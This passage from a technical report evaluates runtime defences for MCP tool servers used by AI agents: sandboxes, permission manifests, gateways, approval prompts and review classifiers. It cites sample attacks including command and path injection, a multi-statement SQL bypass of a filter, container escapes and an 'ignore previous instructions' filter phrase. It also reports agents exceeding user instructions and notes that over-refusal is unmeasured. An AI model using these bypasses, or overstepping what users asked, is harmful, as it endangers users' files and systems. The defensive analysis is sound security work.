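The NSA supports its advice with examples instead of measurements. One is MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers. Before version 0.14.1, it let attackers run code by sending crafted messages (CVE-2025-49596). Such examples show that the dangers are real, but not how much each recommendation would reduce them. In its summary, OWASP argues that one flaw can do more damage because the servers are designed to act with a user's permissions and often in chains.

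Untrusted input reached a sink in 43 of the 53 disclosed flaws, and only six involved unauthorized access, which suggests that developers should start with their handlers. But the count probably understates how common missing logins are, because many people regard them as a configuration choice and never report them as flaws.

The NSA also asks organisations to keep an inventory of their servers, with versions and patch history. On Corelight's workstation, that inventory would have shown the same version for all 15 sets of libraries, so the inventory also needs to include each server's lock file or a software bill of materials, which lists every component. Trent notes that an organisation can then find out within minutes which machines run a vulnerable version.

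## Limiting the damage while the server runs

An organisation can use an inventory to identify what to update once someone has found a flaw. Before the flaw is found, and while the update is pending, the operator can limit what an attacker gains from it. The operator can confine the server, which restricts what it can reach regardless of the arguments it receives, and can also check each call before the handler runs. Confinement deserves priority because it works even if no person or model recognises the attack.

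### Reducing what the server can reach

The oldest way to narrow a local server's rights is to give it its own user account, which can open only the files it needs. A container adds further limits. This command starts the notes server in Docker:

```
docker run -i --rm --read-only --network none \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  -v /home/user/notes:/notes:ro \
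  notes-server@sha256:6b1f...
```

The server runs without a network connection or administrator powers. It can read the notes but not change them, and it can't access the user's other files. The flaw in `count_lines` remains, so `shopping.txt; date` still prints the date. But an injected command can't delete the notes, read the user's private keys or contact the attacker's machine. It can still read every note and return the text to the model, and if the agent also has a tool that sends email, the notes may leak that way.

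The NSA also recommends limits built into the operating system. On Linux, seccomp filters the system calls (requests to the kernel) that a program can make, and AppArmor and SELinux use policies to restrict its access to files and other resources. If a server never needs to start another program, the operator can block the system call that starts one, so command injection fails. For outgoing traffic, the NSA suggests a filtering proxy that allows only specific addresses and methods. Such a proxy can also cover browser tools.

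These measures don't limit what the server can do on a remote service, which grants access based on the credential that the server presents. The NSA describes how users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to their accounts. A hijacked tool could then read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. A token that can only read one repository would have prevented this, even without a sandbox.

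Careless settings can undo a container's protection. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a hijacked server that writes a script into a folder shared with the host machine and gets the script to run on the host. It also warns against giving a server access to the Docker socket, the channel through which programs control Docker, because the server could then start a new container with the host's whole disk attached. Bytebot's container kept an attacker with root access off the host machine, but only as long as no such setting provided a way out.

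The main drawback of confinement is the work of configuring it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own settings. The auditing program mcp-sec-audit can suggest restrictions for a server, but Huang and colleagues admit that its advice is generic, and it doesn't produce a deployable configuration.

Lighter sandboxes may help where containers are impractical. According to *Sandlock* (2026), a container can be too heavy for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. Sandlock is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights. Another option is WebAssembly, a portable format for programs that restricts them to the files and variables they are explicitly given. Most existing servers don't run in WebAssembly, and for those *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) recommends an ordinary sandbox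 such as Docker or Bubblewrap.

### AgentBound, step by step

Android apps declare the permissions they need, and the phone enforces the list. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to MCP servers to spare operators most of the configuration.

Each server comes with a manifest, which describes its purpose and lists the capabilities it needs from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary covers files, environment variables, other programs, the network and devices such as cameras. A manifest for the notes server might look roughly like this:

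```json
{
  "description": "Counts the lines in the user's notes",
  "permissions": ["mcp.ac.filesystem.read", "mcp.ac.system.exec"]
}
```

The second permission is there because `count_lines` starts `wc`.

A developer can write the manifest by hand or let AgentBound draft it. GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation and produces five drafts, which the larger GPT-5 checks against the code and merges. Bühler and colleagues did this for 296 popular servers, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, for a total of $99.25. They want developers to review the result and ship it with the server.

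When the server first starts, the user turns each general capability into a specific permission. "Read files" becomes read access to a particular folder, and "use the network" becomes access to a particular address. If the agent requests something the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound aborts.

A Docker container then enforces the permissions without any changes to the server. It contains only the approved folders and environment variables. After installing the server's package, it looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts, allows traffic to those, and blocks all other traffic.

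The installation happens before the network restrictions apply, so a hijacked dependency whose installer runs code could use the open connection. The firewall also allows traffic by IP address, which several unrelated websites may share.

### How accurate and effective AgentBound was

Bühler and colleagues report a headline accuracy of 80.9% for generated manifests, but this is based on only 21 answers, 17 of them positive. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and about three quarters never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, and four were still discussing it and are not counted in the figure. The developers who replied may also not be typical.

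The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the generated ones. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries (96.5%), but that figure is raised by agreement on capabilities a server plainly doesn't need, such as Bluetooth for a weather server. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the generated manifest omitted something. Under a policy that denies whatever isn't listed, an omission breaks a feature but doesn't create an opening for attackers.

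To test security, the researchers wrote a server that steals a private login key. With the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it. With the file blocked too, it couldn't read the key. They then ran 14 test servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the nine attacks that tried to access forbidden files, programs or addresses.

Most of these servers were malicious, so the test provides less evidence about legitimate servers with flaws. One relevant case is wechat-mcp, which has an SQL injection flaw. AgentBound didn't stop the injection, because the server has to connect to its database and the attack used that connection.

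The sandbox added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time, excluding the time to download and install packages. Once the server was running, operations such as reading a file or fetching a page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on a Linux machine, which is far less than the time a language model takes to produce a single reply.

### A sandbox tested on 150 file-access flaws

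A larger test looked at real flaws in public servers. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, built MCP-FSD, which finds tools that can be tricked into returning private files. For each tool, it uses a language model to draft a policy that allows only the folders the tool should need. It plants a fake credential outside them and makes three tests:

1. Without the sandbox, the attack must return the credential.
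2. With the sandbox, a legitimate call must still work.
3. With the sandbox, the same attack must not return the credential.

The program confirmed 150 flaws this way on macOS. In 38 cases, the attack got past a check the developer had written, but the sandbox still stopped it. This is expected because the operating system applies its limits when a program opens a file. A misleading path, a symlink or a last-second swap makes no difference if the sandbox blocks access to the file being opened.

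The 150 cases don't show how often a sandbox works, because a case counted only if it passed all three tests. The total therefore excludes any flaw that the sandbox failed to contain and any tool that it broke. Huang, Tang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such isolation "reliably" enforces the limits without disrupting the tools. They tested only one legitimate call per tool, which is weak evidence that the tools keep working. They also didn't measure whether the drafted policies were correct.

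### Misuse within the permitted limits

Confinement can't prevent misuse of something the server legitimately needs. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) found the same in its tests of sandboxed code, where attacks that stayed within the permitted capabilities still worked.

In the generated manifests, 83.1% of servers needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A sandbox that only grants or denies "files" and "network" would let a hijacked server in that group read a file and send it away. To protect against this, the sandbox needs to limit access to specific folders and network destinations. Even then, an attacker may be able to send data to a permitted destination. For example, a server allowed to contact GitHub to open bug reports can also publish a secret there.

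Databases have the same problem. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the access that the setup instructions for 254 public database servers call for with the operations in the servers' code. In 81.5% of cases, the instructions called for more access than the code seemed to need. The instructions for 47 servers called for full administrator rights, although 31 of those servers only read or inserted data, which doesn't require such rights. The 81.5% figure may be too high, because a tool that runs whatever query the model writes could need rights that its code doesn't show.

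Ma and colleagues designed MAP for operators who can't easily give each server a separate database account. The operator labels each server as read-only, able to change data, or administrative. Code in the Linux kernel then checks the first word of each query the server sends to the database, and blocks the query if the server's label doesn't allow that command. In a demonstration, a reporting server with an administrator's password tried to delete a table. The database would have carried out the command, but MAP blocked it before it arrived.

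MAP's protection is coarse. It can't limit a read-only server to the tables it ought to read, and messages in formats it doesn't recognise pass unchecked. The PostgreSQL database accepts several statements in one message, and a check on the first word would classify `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE users` as a read. The published tests used only single statements, varying the spaces and capital letters at the start. Ma and colleagues themselves call a separate account with minimal rights "a strong baseline", and it is the better choice where an operator can set one up.

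### Rules for arguments in a gateway

A gateway sits between the host and its servers and can refuse a call before the handler receives it. Suppose an operator still runs a version of the reference Git server that lets `git_diff` overwrite files. A rule such as this one would stop the attack:

```yaml
git_diff:
  target: '^[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9._/~^-]*$'
```

The pattern rejects any value that starts with a dash, as the repaired code does. The operator can add the rule on the day the flaw becomes public, without waiting for the maintainers. This would help with the roughly 30% of disclosed flaws that were probably still exploitable when Shi and colleagues ended their study.

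A gateway can check only the text of an argument. It usually can't resolve a symlink on the server's disk or determine which machine a host name will lead to when the server connects. It therefore works well for enforcing strict patterns and closed lists, but poorly for checking free-form paths and web addresses. The operator also has to block other routes to the server so that an attacker can't bypass the gateway.

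General filters for suspicious text are less useful. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway with six layers, including checks on the argument schema, the agent's privileges and the rate of calls. One layer searches the arguments for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for encoded text. These patterns could catch a clumsy prompt injection, but `../diary.txt` contains none of them. Buyers should therefore check which attacks a product covers. *MCP-DPT* (2026) compared 13 defences for MCP and marked only one as covering DNS rebinding.

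Simple rules add almost no delay. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), copying a file through an MCP server took about 2.3 milliseconds, and a list of permitted actions added at most 0.1 milliseconds. Stricter rules can block legitimate actions. One set, which limited what an agent could do after it had read sensitive data, prevented the forbidden copies but also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate copy to a private destination.

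A gateway can also change which tools the model sees. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways on 524 tasks, adding up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Some gateways show the model every tool at once, while others let it search for tools as it needs them. With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often through the gateways that use search. Nearly all of the difference came from attacks that planted a malicious tool, so the result is weak evidence about flawed handlers. Moving from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 closed the gap in ordinary performance but not the gap in security, which suggests that stronger models won't remove the need for good gateways.

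### People who approve calls

Asking the user to approve each call offers limited protection because people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are harmless and deserve approval.

In a more telling experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and at some point replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic system, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, the detection rates are far too low for manual approval to be a main defence.

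Flawed tools make the task even harder, because the user has to judge a value without knowing what the handler does with it. Few people would recognise a branch name that begins with `--output=` as an instruction to overwrite a file. A chain of tool calls is also easy to approve by mistake. In one attack on the reference Git server, the first call adds a file from outside the repository to the next commit, and the second displays the pending changes, including the file's contents. A user who sees these as ordinary Git commands might well approve both.

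The NSA also points out that an approval tends to stay in force after the server changes. Approval works best when requests are rare and easy to judge, for example before a payment or the deletion of a production database. The operator can leave routine calls to fixed rules and a sandbox.

### A model that reviews calls

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for manual approval, uses a classifier to decide which of Claude Code's actions to block. In the experiment with paid testers, it caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

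Other tests gave less favourable results. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's earlier figures, in which the system missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old branches. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) in that test and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%).

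The gap probably arises because the tests covered different kinds of danger. The separate test was designed to vary how precisely the user described the task, and a reviewer can't tell whether deleting a branch is excessive if the user never said which branches to delete. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges this limit and still recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

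These tests cover agents that exceed their instructions but don't cover handlers that process input unsafely. The reviewing model has much the same difficulty with flawed handlers as a human does, because it can't see the handler's code either.

### SPELLSMITH's warnings and second thoughts

Shi and colleagues tried to give the model some of that missing information without changing the server. Their system, SPELLSMITH, works in three steps.

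It first reads each tool's name, description and input schema and estimates what could go wrong. The estimate covers the tool's dangerous abilities, the parameters that might carry hostile text, and the likely types of flaw. It then adds a warning to the description. For `count_lines`, the new description might read:

```
Count the lines in one of the user's notes.
This tool reads files. "note" may contain untrusted text
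(possible path traversal, CWE-22). Refuse any value that
leads outside the notes folder.
```

Before each call, the model must also check whether the call fits the user's request, whether the user seems authorised to make it, and whether the arguments could trigger the risk in the warning. If something looks wrong, it refuses or changes the call. It can review a result before using it in later calls.

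SPELLSMITH never reads the handler. It could infer from the description that `count_lines` opens files, but probably not that it starts a shell, so the warning above is correct but leaves out the worse flaw.

Shi and colleagues tested the system with 792 attack prompts based on real flaws in 45 servers. The prompts used ten known ways of talking a model out of its safety rules. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

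| Tool description | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6% | 2.2% |
| General warning about this kind of flaw | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.9% | 0.2% |
| Warning from SPELLSMITH | 6.7% | 0.04% |

Review accounted for most of the reduction, cutting the success rate from 56.6% to 2.2% without any warning. A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the right flaw, and better than a true but general statement. Much of the warnings' effect therefore seems to come from making the model cautious, not from telling it what to look for. The percentages in the last column represent very few successes. They are consistent with three attempts per prompt, in which case 0.2% means four successes and 0.04% means one, so the difference between those two rows could be chance.

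A cautious model may also refuse legitimate work, but the study couldn't detect this because all 792 prompts were attacks. A model that refused every request would have scored zero, the best possible result. A useful test would include harmless calls with suspicious-looking values, such as a commit message that contains semicolons or a note about how to delete files. Shi and colleagues also don't report how much time or money the extra review takes.

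Another weakness is that the study tested only one model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models may resist more attacks without help or follow the warnings better, but the study didn't test them. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can see which requests fail and reword them, as VIPER-MCP did when models altered its hostile values. The paper's introduction claims that SPELLSMITH is robust against adversarial attacks and outperforms code repairs, but the paper reports no results for either claim.

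SPELLSMITH is therefore a reasonable stopgap for a server that nobody can repair and that only a trusted host can reach. The 0.04% is not a good reason to leave a known flaw in place.

### What the defences cost

Most studies measured delay more carefully than lost function:

| Defence | Added delay | Effect on legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBound's container | 90 to 430 ms at the start, then under 1 ms per operation on average | Not measured |
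| Sandbox for the 150 file-access flaws | Not reported | One legitimate call per tool worked |
| MAP | 0.028 ms per query on average | Legitimate operations worked on 123 servers |
| Rules for what follows a sensitive read | At most 0.16 ms for the fastest version | Refused an unrelated note and a legitimate copy |
| Anthropic's classifier | Described as small | Blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in one test and 20% of safe ones in another |
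| SPELLSMITH | Not reported | Not tested |

MAP also reduced the database's queries per second by 13.6%, which might matter on a busy system. Otherwise, speed is hardly a reason to go without confinement. Operators are more likely to abandon a defence because it blocks their work than because it is slow, so it makes sense to run new rules in a trial mode first. MAP has one that records what it would have blocked but lets everything through.

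### Repair and runtime defence on the same flaw

Few studies apply a repair and a runtime defence to the same flaw. The closest case is the `git_add` flaw in the reference Git server. The repair made the server add files through the `git` program, which refuses files from outside the repository. Huang, Tang and colleagues tested a sandbox by running the attack on the unrepaired version. The planted credential appeared in the tool's output when there was no sandbox. When the sandbox was on, the operating system blocked the tool from opening the file, but adding an ordinary file still worked.

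Both measures stop this attack, but they protect different things. The sandbox allowed access to the whole workspace, so if a user keeps several repositories there, the old server could still copy a file from one into another. The repaired server blocks this. But the sandbox also protects private files from flaws that nobody has reported yet. For example, it would protect against the later flaw in which a `.git` file redirected the server to another repository, provided that repository is outside the workspace.

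AgentBound did not block the SQL injection attack on wechat-mcp, but a parameterised query would remove the flaw. A database account with fewer permissions would at least have limited what the attacker could read or change.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested code changes more broadly on servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency. After they added input checks, logging and restrictions on destinations, the problems reported by their checker fell from 27 to 16. The checker counts weaknesses in the servers' definitions and controls, not successful attacks. They also repeated one attack, in which the agent copied an address chosen by the attacker from a picture into a call that sends data. The original server accepted the address, but the hardened one refused it.

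Hao and Tan note that static checks of the servers couldn't have revealed this flow from picture to address, which appeared only in a record of the calls made at runtime. The fix still belonged in the handler. The server could refuse the address because it wasn't on the list of permitted destinations, without knowing that it came from a picture.
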